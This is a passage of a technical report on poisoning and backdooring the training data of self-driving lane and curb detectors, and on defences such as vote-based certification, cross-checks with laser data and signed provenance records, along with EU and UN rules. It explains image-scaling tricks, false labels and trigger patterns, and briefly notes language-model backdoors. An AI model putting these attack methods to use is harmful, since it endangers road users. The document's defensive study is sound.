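A developer can test for the resizing trick by shrinking an image, enlarging it again and comparing the result with the original, as Reif (2024) describes in *The Image Scaling Attack and Unveiling its Risks in Traffic Sign Classification*. Suppose an attacker takes a row of eight grey pixels, each with the value 90, and changes every fourth one to 200. If the resizing function keeps only those two pixels, the enlarged row has eight pixels of 200. It differs from the attacked row by an average of 82.5 per pixel, while an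 untouched grey row would not change at all.

Small changes are harder to find this way. If the attacker hides only a pair of cones that cover 1 percent of the picture, averaging over the whole picture makes the difference a hundredth as large, and it could be indistinguishable from the loss of fine detail that any shrinking causes. Comparing small patches one at a time would help. The attack by Han and colleagues should be easier to detect because it swaps the entire road scene, but they left such checks for future work.

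In *The Image Scaling Attack*, Reif, Stolz and colleagues tried another check on traffic-sign images. The attack changes pixels at regular intervals, creating a repeating pattern that becomes visible when software breaks the image into waves of different frequencies. The pattern appeared in the attacked images, but also in harmless ones that the researchers had only shrunk. This check would therefore raise many false alarms in a dataset of resized photographs.

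A developer can also try to repair an image by replacing each pixel that the resizing function uses with the median of its neighbours. Reif rates such repairs as very successful. But in Han and colleagues' example, the cones were still there after the repair. Their image shrank by a factor of only 16, compared with about 156 in the traffic-sign tests, so the attacker may have had to change many of the neighbouring pixels too.

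Preventing the trick may be easier than detecting it. If the resizing function gives every original pixel equal weight, an attacker has to change so many pixels that people would notice. Such functions are slower and can blur the image. Reif lists the Pillow image library as resistant to the trick, but this is hard to reconcile with the lane-detection results. The UltraFast detector used Pillow, and the attack still turned the lanes it detected by an average of up to 30.3 degrees. Images altered to get past Pillow may look less normal at full size.

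### Checking labels against other measurements

A false label may contradict other records of the same street. For a curb, software can check laser measurements for a step in height where the label is. For a lane line, it can compare labels from two drives past the same place. In the white-square attack on TuSimple, the false labels were nearly 2 metres out of place at a distance of 20 metres. If labels from two drives normally agree to within 50 centimetres, flagging differences of more than 1 metre would catch them.

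TuSimple also allows a simpler comparison, because each labelled picture is the last of 20 frames in a short video. If an attacker edits cones into only the labelled frame, the cones will be missing from the frame before it.

These comparisons depend on records that the attacker could not change. For laser data, measured distances are safer to use than the output of a trained detector, which could have its own backdoor. The checks will also raise false alarms at roadworks, on roads with repainted lines, and in places where the car's estimate of its position was wrong. Comparing labels does not detect the resizing trick, which leaves the labels correct. Han and colleagues did not test their attacks against laser data or repeated drives.

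### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the effect of poisoned images without having to find them. The method divides the training set into k separate shares and trains one model on each. Each model votes on the class of a new image, and the class with the most votes wins. Since every training image belongs to only one share, m added images can affect at most m models. An image's share depends only on the image itself, for example on the sum of its pixel values, so adding one image does not move any others to a different share.

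Suppose 11 models vote on whether a picture shows a curb cut or a curb, and "curb cut" wins by 9 to 2. An attacker who had added three poisoned images could have changed at most three votes, and "curb cut" would still have won by 6 to 5. A fourth image could have reversed the result. Apart from a small correction for ties, the number of added or removed images that cannot change the result is

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

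rounded down. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because the altered version may go to a different share. The 9 to 2 result is therefore safe against only one altered image.

This guarantee also covers a picture with a backdoor trigger if models trained on clean data would classify that picture correctly by a large enough majority.

Protecting a prediction against 20 altered images, the number Han and colleagues used, would require the winning class to lead by 81 votes, which takes at least 81 models. Dividing TuSimple among them would leave each with about 45 images, probably too few to learn lane detection well. A dataset of a million images would give each model about 12,300.

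### What voting costs

Levine and Feizi tested their method on 39,209 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The last column of the table shows the largest number of changes to the training set that is guaranteed not to affect the result for at least half of the test images.

| Changes covered | Models | Accuracy | Guaranteed number of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any images added or removed | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
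| Any images added or removed | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| Labels only | 50 | 97.1% | 25 |
| Labels only | 400 | 95.8% | 176 |

More models make a larger lead in the vote possible, but each has fewer images to learn from. With 100 models, a single model correctly classified only 35.6 percent of the signs, so the votes were often close and the guarantee was weaker than with 50.

The version that defends against altered labels assumes that nobody has tampered with the pictures, so all the models can use features learned from all the pictures, without their labels. As a result, it loses much less accuracy. It could protect against a dishonest annotator who can change only labels, but not against someone who edits cones into the images.

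Wang and Feizi tested the general method on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. A single model classified 52.5 percent of them correctly, three voting models 35.9 percent and sixteen 18.3 percent. The models in the larger groups were also smaller, which may explain part of the drop. Accuracy fell less, from 97.0 percent with one model to 83.2 percent with sixteen, when the right category only had to be among the top 100 guesses. Choosing among a few street classes is also easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so a curb model might lose less accuracy too.

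Training all sixteen models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single large one, but classifying images with them took about six to eight times as long. That would be a problem in a car that has to process at least ten images a second.

Voting among sixteen models can guarantee a result against at most eight changes, but it also weakened larger attacks. With 32 poisoned photographs, the black square's success rate fell from 70 percent with one model to 23 percent with sixteen. With 128 poisoned photographs, it fell only from 95 to 84 percent.

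### Stronger guarantees from the same data

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each share of the data to train several models in a fixed pattern. Rearranging the shares further may add little protection. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues, from an unproven assumption, that voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the models learn as efficiently as possible from little data.

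Mohgaonkar and colleagues improved the guarantee for false labels in 2026. The original formula assumes that one false label is enough to change a model's vote, while they calculate how many it would take. Suppose 11 models agree and changing each model's vote would take 30 false labels. An attacker has to change six votes to change the result, which takes at least 180 false labels. The original formula would guarantee the result against only five.

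On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, this calculation guaranteed results against up to 26.5 percent more false labels with 10 models than with 1,000. A developer might therefore not need to divide the data into tiny shares. However, the exact calculation applies to idealised networks of infinite width, and it does not cover altered pictures.

The method from Sosnin and colleagues trains on the data without dividing it. At each step, it calculates the lowest and highest value that each weight could have reached if an attacker had altered a set number of examples. It then works out the worst result that any weights within those ranges could produce. Mohgaonkar and colleagues, who developed a competing method, say the ranges become too wide to be useful after a few training steps, especially with more than two classes. They also say Sosnin's method has been tested only on small networks.

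### Voting on pixels and lane positions

Nobody appears to have published a version of the voting method for segmentation or lane detection, but work on text suggests one is possible. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), 20 language models, each trained on a separate share of the data, voted on each word or piece of a word. With 10 percent of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 9 to 47 percent of the time against a single model and less than 3 percent of the time against the group. Like text generation, segmentation consists of many small choices, so models could vote on the class of each pixel.

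For lane positions, a developer could take the median of the models' estimates instead of counting votes. If 11 models estimate a lane line's position and poisoning has affected at most five of them, the median always lies within the range of the other six estimates. If all 11 would agree to within 10 centimetres without poisoning, the poisoned models could move the median by at most 10 centimetres, even if they placed the line 2 metres away.

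Video makes it harder to divide the data safely. If the nearly identical images from one drive went to different shares, one altered recording could affect many models. The developer would have to keep each recording in a single share, or keep everything from one supplier in a single share so that a dishonest supplier could change only one vote. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) points out that the guarantee does not require independent examples, but the developer must know how many shares a single change can affect.

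Rare situations are a more serious problem, because voting limits the influence of any small group of images, including correct ones. If a type of driveway entrance appears in 10 of a million images, at least 71 of 81 models will be trained without an example of it, and they can outvote the rest. Starting all the models from the same pretrained model could help them recognise such entrances from fewer examples. But a backdoor in that shared model could affect every vote, and the guarantee would not cover it.

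## Labels made by software, generated scenes and models that skip the labels

Software can now produce many of the labels that annotators used to draw, and some driving models learn without any labels for curbs or lane lines. With these methods, fewer people can tamper with a label. But a fault in the software affects every image it labels, and developers still need to test models against answers that people have checked.

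### Curbs from differences in height

A curb and a painted stripe can cover the same pixels in a camera image, but only the curb has a step, which a laser scanner can measure. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Annotation-Free Curb Detection Leveraging Altitude Difference Image*, used such steps to train a curb detector without annotators. Their software turns each laser scan into a picture in which the value of a pixel is

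f = (1/M) · Σ |z − zₙ| / dₙ

where z is the height at that pixel, zₙ is the height at one of its M neighbours and dₙ is the distance to that neighbour in pixels. On a flat road f is zero, with or without paint. At the foot of a 12-centimetre curb, three of a pixel's eight neighbours might lie on top of the curb, one of them directly alongside and two diagonally. The value is then (12 + 2 × 12/√2) / 8, or about 3.6 centimetres.

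The labels come from a hand-written curb finder published in 2020. It separates the ground from everything else, then looks for ground points whose neighbours differ in height by an amount between two preset limits. It sorts these points into the left and right sides of the road, fits a smooth boundary to each side and drops the points far from it. Ma and colleagues added a step that removes vehicles, then projected the remaining curb points into the image as labels.

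They used the 7,100 scans from *CurbNet*, whose developers had corrected the labels by hand, and kept 1,400 for the test. A detected curb pixel counted as correct if it was within 10 centimetres of the labelled curb. Both missed and false curb pixels lower the F1 score.

| Curb detector | Input | Training labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written method from 2020 | laser | none | 88.04 |
| *CurbNet* | laser | software, corrected by hand | 94.80 |
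| Ma and colleagues, largest model | laser height differences | software | 96.51 |
| Ma and colleagues, same model | camera | software | 87.88 |

The trained model did better than the program that supplied its labels. Scattered labelling mistakes partly cancel out in training, and removing vehicles and adding a final curve-fitting step probably helped too.

The last row matters most for a car that steers by camera. Ma and colleagues attribute the lower score mainly to curbs that are the same colour as the road and to poor lighting. A laser can therefore supply labels for a camera model, but those labels don't make curbs easier to see in the images.

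All these scores may be higher than they would be on unfamiliar streets, because the paper doesn't state whether the training and test scans come from different places. Bai and colleagues measured how much the choice of test scans can change a score, using their own software-made labels. Their model's F1 score was 98.2 when they picked the test scans at random from one drive, and 91.4 when they held back the last tenth of the drive for testing.

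### A curb drawn across a driveway

In the labelling method that Bai and colleagues used, a neural network, itself trained on labelled scans, first sorts the laser points into 20 categories, such as road, sidewalk and vegetation. The program then divides the ground into squares of 20 by 20 centimetres. It labels a square as part of a curb if the square contains both road and non-road points and their average heights differ by less than 30 centimetres.

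That limit excludes branches hanging over the road, but there is no minimum height, so a square could still count as curb at a curb cut, where the sidewalk meets the road at the same level.

The next step could make this worse. Where a parked car hides part of a curb, the program searches up to 7.8 metres ahead for the continuation and fills the gap with points 10 centimetres apart. Many driveways are narrower than 7.8 metres, so the program could draw an unbroken curb across the entrance. A camera model trained on these labels would learn the same mistake, and testing it against labels from the same program would not reveal the error.

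A rule based on height has different weaknesses. If its lower limit were 5 centimetres, it would miss every 4-centimetre curb. It would also leave curb cuts unlabelled, which is correct if the label is meant to mark a step, but it could not tell a driveway from a pedestrian crossing. Lane paint needs a separate rule because it has no height. Ma and colleagues mention methods that find it by how strongly it reflects the laser and by assuming that neighbouring lanes are equally wide.

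A developer who uses labels from geometry has to trust these limits and the alignment of the laser with the camera. For the camera in the first section, an alignment error of half a degree shifts every label by about 5.6 pixels. A 12-centimetre curb 20 metres ahead is only about four pixels tall, so a vertical shift of that size would make its label miss it completely.

### Labels from a closer look

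A car's own perception model would be a poor source of labels because it would repeat its own mistakes. The self-driving company Motional points out that the model also has only milliseconds to process each image and runs on a limited computer. Software that labels recordings afterwards can take longer, run a larger model and use later images from the same recording.

A Tesla patent by Elluswamy, Bauch and colleagues (2021), *Generating ground truth for machine learning from time series elements*, applies this to lane lines. The program takes about 30 seconds of images and, for each stretch of a line, uses the image that shows it most accurately, usually one taken when the car was close. It joins the stretches into a three-dimensional curve using the car's recorded movements. The whole curve then becomes the label for a single image, such as the first, and the model learns to predict the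 full line from that image alone.

Accuracy falls sharply with distance. With the camera in the first section, an error of one pixel moves a point on the road 60 metres ahead by about 4 metres, but a point 5 metres ahead by less than 3 centimetres. To use the closer view, the developer has to trust the record of the car's movements. If the recorded heading is off by half a degree over the 55 metres between those two positions, the far end of the line shifts sideways by about half a metre.

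On November 24, 2026, Tesla received a broader patent on the same idea, number US12807177B2. Nebula's *Tesla patents method to improve car camera training data using later images* reproduces its first claim, in which a system collects images from a car at one moment and again later, and obtains labels for the later images. The system uses those labels to fill in or correct a value that was uncertain in the earlier images, then stores both sets. On the residential street, a parked van might hide the driveway in the first image. Two seconds later the lowered curb is visible, and the program can add it to the first image's labels.

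The examiner at first rejected the application, according to Prosecution Insights' *Vision-Based System Training with Simulated Content*. An earlier Tesla filing had described labelling the distant parts of a lane line from later images, and another applicant had described storing such labels. A patent doesn't show whether Tesla uses the method or how accurate the resulting labels are.

Labels from later images can mark things that are not visible in the image the model is given. If a van hides a driveway, the model can only guess where the driveway is from the surroundings or use what it has memorised about the street. In the memorisation tests described earlier, models drew road edges that no camera could see, and training on labels of this kind would reward that.

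Another Tesla filing describes a system that combines data from many trips through the same place. According to Not Tesla App's *How Tesla Will Automate Data Labeling for FSD*, the system builds a three-dimensional model of the area and uses it to label new images taken there. The model could include a curb that parked cars hide on most days. But if a road authority moved a lane line, the system would label new images with the line's old position until someone updated the model.

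### When a general model does the labelling

A developer can also use a general segmentation model to outline every curb. The best method that Sheng and colleagues tested in 2024 took 4.77 seconds per photograph, so one computer could label a million photographs in about 55 days. Labelling them finely by hand would take an estimated 750 working years.

The quality was much too low for unchecked use. Of the images in which the original version of this method marked a curb, 77 percent counted as false alarms, often because it had included the sidewalk. Keeping only the most confident of any overlapping detections reduced that to 30 percent, but the method then missed more curbs. Pedestrians took the photographs, and the models date from 2024, so the figures do not measure what a carmaker's labelling software can do in 2026. They do show why a developer should test a general model on curbs specifically,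 even if it outlines cars and people well.

People can correct labels suggested by software instead of drawing every label themselves. TeslaMagz's *Tesla 2D-to-3D annotation system* describes a Tesla patent that transfers labels from one sensor's data to another's and lets reviewers confirm or change the result. A small curb that the software left unlabelled is easier for a reviewer to miss than a curb label that covers half the sidewalk, because nothing on the screen draws attention to the omission.

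Automatic labelling also creates new ways to poison the data. A labelling model with a backdoor can give a false label to any image that contains the trigger, even though nobody has tampered with the image or the label. If the trigger were two cones beside a driveway, for example, a driver who filmed them might add false labels to the data, which could not happen if an honest annotator drew the labels.

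Marks on the road could have a similar effect without a backdoor. If a dirty patch deceives the labelling software as well as the car, and no reviewer catches the error, the false lane line becomes a training label. An attack on a few passing cars would then also poison the next model. A program that checks the same stretch of road from close up or with a laser might reject the false label.

The voting defence in the previous section would offer little protection against a faulty labelling model. If that model labelled all the images, its fault could reach every voting model.

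### Scenes that come with their own labels

A simulator draws each curb at a specified position, so it can label every pixel exactly. Pomerleau's artificial roads for ALVINN already had this advantage in the 1980s. A program that generates video from examples lacks it because nobody specifies where each curb goes. If the developer requests a street with a driveway on the right, the generator may draw something else, so someone has to check the picture or label it afterwards.

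*Vision-based system training with simulated content*, a Tesla filing reproduced on Justia, describes a system that builds simulated scenes from real roads. The system takes road edges, and optionally lane lines, from the labels of real recordings, without needing the original video. It fills in the surroundings from templates, such as trees, houses and parked cars for a suburb, then varies the weather, traffic, signs and obstructions. Each version comes with its own labels, and the developer trains the model on real and simulated images together.

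Generated scenes could help most with rare places, such as the driveway entrance that appeared in one image out of 100,000. A simulator can draw 100 versions of one entrance almost immediately, but they will contain only the variations that its programmers thought of. They may miss the cracked edges, leaves in the gutter and patches of old asphalt found on real driveways.

A model trained on generated scenes may still fail on real roads, even if the labels are exact. To measure the benefit of the scenes, a developer should train the same model with and without them and test both versions on real streets. The test must exclude streets whose road edges were used to generate the scenes, or it will again favour a model that has memorized its training streets.

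Errors in the original labels also multiply. If an attacker moved the road edge in 20 recordings and the simulator made 50 versions of each, the training set would contain 1,000 generated scenes with a false edge. The share of scenes with a false edge stays the same if the simulator also makes 50 versions of each of the other recordings. It rises if the developer generates extra versions only of rare scenes and the altered recordings are among them.

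### Damaged shapes that a generator passed on

Some researchers have found that generating extra training data weakens poisoning attacks, because a generator mainly reproduces what most examples share. In July 2026, Lazrag, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues reported the opposite for three-dimensional shapes in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud*.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to tell two kinds of object apart, using 1,500 examples of each. They poisoned the training set by removing half the points from some objects of one kind, but left the labels correct. In one version, they trained the model directly on these objects. In the other, they first trained a generator on them, then used the generator's new shapes to teach the model that kind of object.

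| Share of the class poisoned | Attack success, original shapes | Attack success, generated shapes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 12% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 17.6% |

The measure understates the harm because it divides the additional missed objects by all 600 test objects, when only 300 belonged to the attacked class. At the highest rate, the model trained on generated shapes therefore missed about 106 more of those 300 than before the attack, compared with about 35 more for the model trained on the originals.

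The experiment is only loosely related to road scenes, because its shapes came from ModelNet, a collection of computer-designed objects, rather than from a laser scanner on a car. Few attackers could alter 40 percent of a class, and the poisoning made the model worse in general instead of planting a backdoor. The generated shapes also replaced the original ones, whereas a carmaker would probably mix the two. The useful lesson for developers is to check the data before it reaches the generator, because the generator can spread a defect to shapes that nobody altered.

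### Learning from the driver

End-to-end driving models, such as the one in the NVIDIA study, do without most of the labels because they learn from the driver's path. Waymo's planning models still depended on a perception model for the road lines.

A driver's path contains less information about a curb than a label does. A driver who stays a metre from the edge of the road leaves the same path beside a 12-centimetre curb as beside a painted stripe. The model learns to tell them apart only from occasions when the difference affected the driving, such as parking or turning into a driveway. Such occasions are rare, and turns of every kind made up only 5.2 percent of NVIDIA's data.

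Some end-to-end models, such as DiffusionDrive, still train partly on map labels. Even models that train without labels need them for testing. NVIDIA's simulator had to record where the drivable area ended, and the NAVSIM test relies on maps, some of which omit part of the road.

Developers who train models this way have to trust the drivers and whoever stores their recordings. An attacker might not have to change the recorded driving. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play a car racing game by copying recorded play. They added a red square of 3 by 3 pixels to the corner of some of the images in which the recorded player was accelerating. They left the recorded actions unchanged, so each image was still paired with the player's real action.

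The altered images made up 2.31 percent of the training set. When the square appeared in a new image, the poisoned model accelerated 96 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for an unpoisoned one. Without the square, it played almost as well as the unpoisoned model, with an average score of 839 compared with 841.

The square's effect depended heavily on when it appeared. Showing it at 100 random moments reduced one model's average score only from 833 to 795, because accelerating on a straight road does little harm. When the researchers chose moments when the model would almost certainly have taken another action, such as turning left, the average fell to about −4,700, though with a wide margin of error.

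The attacker has to read the model's probabilities while it drives to choose those moments, and then insert the square into its images, neither of which someone standing beside a road can do. The game's images were also only 96 pixels wide, and another program had produced the recorded play. If a real attack needed the same share of the data, the attacker would have to alter about 189 of NVIDIA's 8,192 hours, far more than an outsider could alter unnoticed. The experiment does not show whether a smaller share would be enough in a larger collection.

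Some driving models also build on a language model. This adds another supplier to trust, since poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a language model before anyone trains it to drive.

### Labels that a developer can recompute

These methods can also make tampering easier to detect. The program Ma and colleagues use to label curbs is deterministic, so it always produces the same labels from the same scan. A developer who keeps the original scans can run the program again and compare the results with the stored labels to find any that someone has changed. When labels are drawn by hand, a difference is weak evidence of tampering, because two honest annotators rarely draw exactly the same line.

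Recomputing the labels would expose all 26 false labels that dishonest annotators got past their reviewers in the earlier example. It would not expose an altered scan, a change to the labelling program or a picture that shows something different when the training software shrinks it. But it is easier for a company to have several people review one program than to watch dozens of annotators.

An independent sensor, such as a laser, provides a second check on the camera. A painted stripe that looks like a curb has no step for the laser to measure, and a dirt pattern designed to fool a camera may not work on a laser. If people review the places where the two sensors disagree, an attacker has to fool both in the same way. This protection disappears if the developer copies the laser's labels into the camera's training data, because there are then no independent labels to compare them with.

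Mistakes in labels made by software are also easier to correct. If a height limit turns out to be too strict, the developer can change one number and run the program again overnight. To relabel the 25,000 Vistas images, people had to look at every picture again.

Someone still has to discover that the limit is wrong. If the program mislabels about 2 percent of curb cuts, people would have to check about 750 randomly chosen ones to measure that rate to within one percentage point, which would take 12.5 hours at a minute each. They could not draw the 750 from the program's own list of curb cuts, because it would omit any that the program had labelled as curb.

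## Records of where training data came from, and what rules require

When a curb label has been computed from laser scans, a developer who keeps the scans can recompute it to see whether someone has changed it. This check does not work for labels drawn by hand, so the developer needs a record of who drew each one and what has happened to it since. With such records, which engineers call provenance, a developer can detect later tampering and find a bad supplier's images faster, but cannot tell whether a label was originally correct. Most of the detailed advice on keeping these records is voluntary, and the EU AI Act's rules on training data do not apply directly to vehicles.

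### The record for one picture

For the picture of the residential street, a useful record might contain these entries:

| Entry | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Place and direction | coordinates, facing north | keeping test streets out of training |
| Time | March 14, 2026, 4:20 pm | telling old lane lines from repainted ones |
| Sensor | front camera, 1280 by 720 pixels, mounting angle | finding labels that a misaligned camera shifted |
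| Permission | own recording, or the licence of a public dataset | checking that commercial use is legal |
| People | annotator 17, reviewer 42 | finding other labels by the same person |
| Label set | version 2.0 | knowing which classes the annotator could choose |
| Changes | reviewer 42 corrected the curb label on April 2 | restoring an earlier version |
| Models | curb detector 3.1 | finding the cars that a bad label affects |

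The label-set version matters because it affects what a missing label means. Version 1.2 of Mapillary's Vistas labels had no class for driveways, so a picture without a driveway label may still show one. In version 2.0, a missing driveway label means that the picture shows no driveway or that the annotator overlooked one.

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends storing every resized, cropped or flipped copy of an image as a new entry. Reviewers could then look at the shrunken copy, where the resizing trick becomes visible. But the advice covers only copies that the developer keeps, so reviewers have nothing to look at if the training software shrinks each image temporarily and discards the result.

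### From questionnaires to databases

The best-known proposal for documenting training sets is *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), in which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues pointed out that machine learning had no standard process for it. They proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those supplied with electronic components, which give a part's operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The questions for datasets cover motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance (*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021).

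A datasheet describes the whole dataset. A developer can learn from it that a contractor labelled the images, but usually not which annotator drew a particular curb.

Many datasheets also lack the information that would help most after someone tampers with the data. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that the documentation for public datasets was most complete on their uses, followed by the reasons for creating them. It was least complete on how people had collected and processed the data, and often omitted this entirely. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) argues that a few extra questions would make datasheets good security documents. That seems optimistic, since many publishers don't answer the existing questions.

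*Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) describes how language models can extract details such as the data source, the collecting team and the place of collection from written descriptions. A program can then search these details as separate fields, but the method cannot recover details that were never recorded.

The NSA guidance recommends recording the data's origin and every later change in a database where people can add entries but not alter old ones. It also recommends content credentials, which attach a record of a file's origin and edits to the file itself in a form that software can check.

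### One changed label

The developer needs a fingerprint of the data to detect changes. The hashes that protect some web-hosted pictures serve as fingerprints for individual files. A hash function always turns the same file into the same fixed-length code, and with a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that produces that code.

A hash tree combines the codes of many files into one. Suppose a dataset has four images, and a toy hash function turns each image and its label into a code of up to three digits: 412, 87, 655 and 230. The rule for combining two codes is to keep the last three digits of

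7 × left code + 3 × right code

The first pair gives 3,145, so its code is 145. The second pair gives 5,275, so its code is 275. Combining 145 and 275 gives 1,840, and the fingerprint of the whole dataset is 840.

Now someone changes the third image's label from "curb cut" to "curb", which changes its code from 655 to 318. The code of the second pair becomes 916, and the fingerprint of the whole dataset becomes 763. A developer who kept the old codes can follow the differences down the tree to the third image.

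The toy version has only 1,000 possible codes, so an attacker could easily find a second change that brings the result back to 840. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible codes. The tree also makes it quick to check a single image. In a dataset of a million images, the check requires about 20 other codes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) built such a tree for a set of sound recordings. Each recording's code is

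SHA-256(identifier, label, hash of the recording, hash of the processed recording)

The training program recomputes the fingerprint before it loads any data and stops if the result has changed.

A fingerprint alone does not help if the attacker can replace the stored copy of it. A digital signature makes such a replacement detectable. The supplier's software uses a secret key to compute a signature from the fingerprint, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that fingerprint. An attacker who changes a label can compute a new fingerprint but cannot sign it without the secret key.

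Under the NSA guidance, the original data has a signature, and each person who changes the data signs the new version. If the database fails its check before a training run, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database. The agencies also advise signatures that a quantum computer could not forge. One reason to adopt them early, according to Dahme, is that developers may rely on the same signed data for a decade or more.

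### Forty-eight trucks

Dahme also tested what an attacker could do to labels without such protection. The dataset had about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at intersections in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4 percent of them and trucks 2.7 percent. He relabelled 48 trucks, 0.5 percent of the dataset, as cars and trained a small neural network. On average over three runs, it classified 95.7 percent of the trucks in the test set as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 percent.

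These figures are hard to reconcile. If the network had recognised nearly all the trucks before the attack and then missed 95.7 percent of them, its accuracy should have fallen by about 2.6 percentage points (2.7 × 0.957). Its accuracy did not fall, so it may have missed many trucks even before the attack, although Dahme reports that it missed almost none. The 48 relabelled trucks were also about a quarter of all the trucks in the training set, so their small share of the whole set makes the attack look more efficient than it was.

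Dahme is still right that overall accuracy can hide a complete failure on a rare class, such as curb cuts. Scoring each class separately would reveal such a failure, provided the test labels are correct.

### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature shows that someone with the supplier's key signed the data and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the label was correct to begin with.

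| What happened | What the hashes and signatures show |
|---|---|
| An intruder changed a label after signing | a mismatch, unless the intruder had a signing key |
| A server sent an altered copy of a public dataset | a mismatch, if the publisher signed the original |
| An annotator drew a false label and signed it | no mismatch, but the record names the annotator |
| Honest annotators followed an altered manual | no mismatch, unless the manual had a signature too |
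| A supplier used the resizing trick before delivery | no mismatch |
| A driver staged a scene with cones | no mismatch |

Signatures work best against outsiders, but the most likely attackers are employees, suppliers and intruders using stolen logins. The main benefit against employees is that a signature links a false label to a name, which may deter some of them. If an intruder signs with a stolen key, the name on the label is that of the key's owner.

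The agencies acknowledge a similar limit for content credentials, which cannot by themselves show whether a piece of content is "true". They also advise developers to consider asking suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data. A supplier could honestly certify this for a dataset with a backdoor that nobody has found.

### After someone finds a fault

Records save the most work when a developer knows which source is suspect. Suppose a developer learns that a contractor who labelled 5,000 of a million images falsified some of the labels. Without records of who labelled each image, people would have to check the whole million, which takes about 8,300 hours at 30 seconds per image. With records, they could check the contractor's 5,000 in about 42 hours, or remove them immediately.

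The next step is to find every model trained on those images, then every model derived from one of those models, and finally the cars that run them. The agencies advise developers to track training data across such families of models.

Removing the images does not repair a model that has already learned from them. The safest fix is to retrain it without them, from a starting model that was not trained on them either. Continuing to train the existing model on clean images takes less computation, but if those images never show the trigger, the extra training may do little to remove the model's response to it.

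How long retraining takes depends on which stage of training used the faulty data. Small models can train in hours, but repeating general pretraining can take months, as it would for Google's 300 million web images. The voting defence would reduce the retraining needed to remove the data. If the developer had kept all of the contractor's images in one share of the data, only one of the voting models would need retraining.

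The developer may also have to replace the data it removed. If the contractor had labelled most of the images of unusual driveways, a model trained without those images would probably do worse at such driveways. Relabelling 5,000 images in fine detail, at 1.5 hours each, would take 7,500 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work for one person.

### What the binding rules cover

Before a vehicle goes on sale in the EU, an authority has to approve it under safety and environmental rules, as Squire Patton Boggs' *AI Act and the auto sector* explains. This system includes UN Regulation 155, which requires carmakers to manage the risk of cyberattacks, and UN Regulation 156, which requires them to manage software updates. Both are binding in the EU and in other countries that apply them.

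Such rules are hard to apply to training data. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to establish an informal working group*, submitted to the UN's vehicle rules forum, states that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. An authority can ask a carmaker how it protects its labels, but has no agreed standard for judging the answer.

A UN forum approved new rules for automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but they were not yet in force in December. They require audited safety management, monitoring after sale and a data recorder. On July 30, the United Nations (2026) sent member countries the draft of one of the rules, provisionally numbered 185. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of those countries object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of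 January 2027. It covers automated driving systems, so it does not apply to the lane keeping assist in most new cars.

These rules rely more on a carmaker's evidence and safety management than on fixed tests, so records of training data could become part of that evidence. In September 2025 WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, submitted a *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (2025). Any such guidance would probably help authorities more than bind carmakers. The forum's own *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026) explains the automated driving rules without adding obligations.

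For fully automated vehicles, the EU already has binding approval rules of its own, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act has more specific rules on data, but it does not cover vehicles. It requires developers of high-risk AI systems to use training and test data that meets quality criteria, including criteria for its origin and labelling. The EU's vehicle approval laws are in Section B of the Act's Annex I. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, lists the few articles that apply to products under Section B, and Article 10 is not among them.

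Article 107 does apply, and it can bring the data criteria into vehicle rules indirectly. When the European Commission adopts certain detailed approval rules for AI safety components in vehicles, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, according to DATUREX's *Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858*. That wording lets the Commission require less than Article 10 does.

ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), a summary for the transport industry, can easily mislead carmakers. It gives August 2, 2028 as the date when high-risk duties start to apply to vehicle safety components. For vehicles approved under the Section B laws, this conflicts with the amended text of the Act.

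### What carmakers can choose to follow

The NSA guidance came out on May 22, 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). Its advice on hashes, signatures and change records would suit a carmaker, but the agencies wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that use AI, such as defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The agencies also suggest that an abrupt change in performance points to an attack and a gradual one to changing conditions. This is of limited use against a backdoor, because a backdoored model performs normally until its trigger appears.

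ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, is closer to carmakers' needs. It covers safety-related AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds, and helps a manufacturer argue that such a system poses no unreasonable risk. ISO's summary of the draft lists data quality and completeness among its subjects. The first edition of the specification came out in December 2024, and adoption is voluntary.

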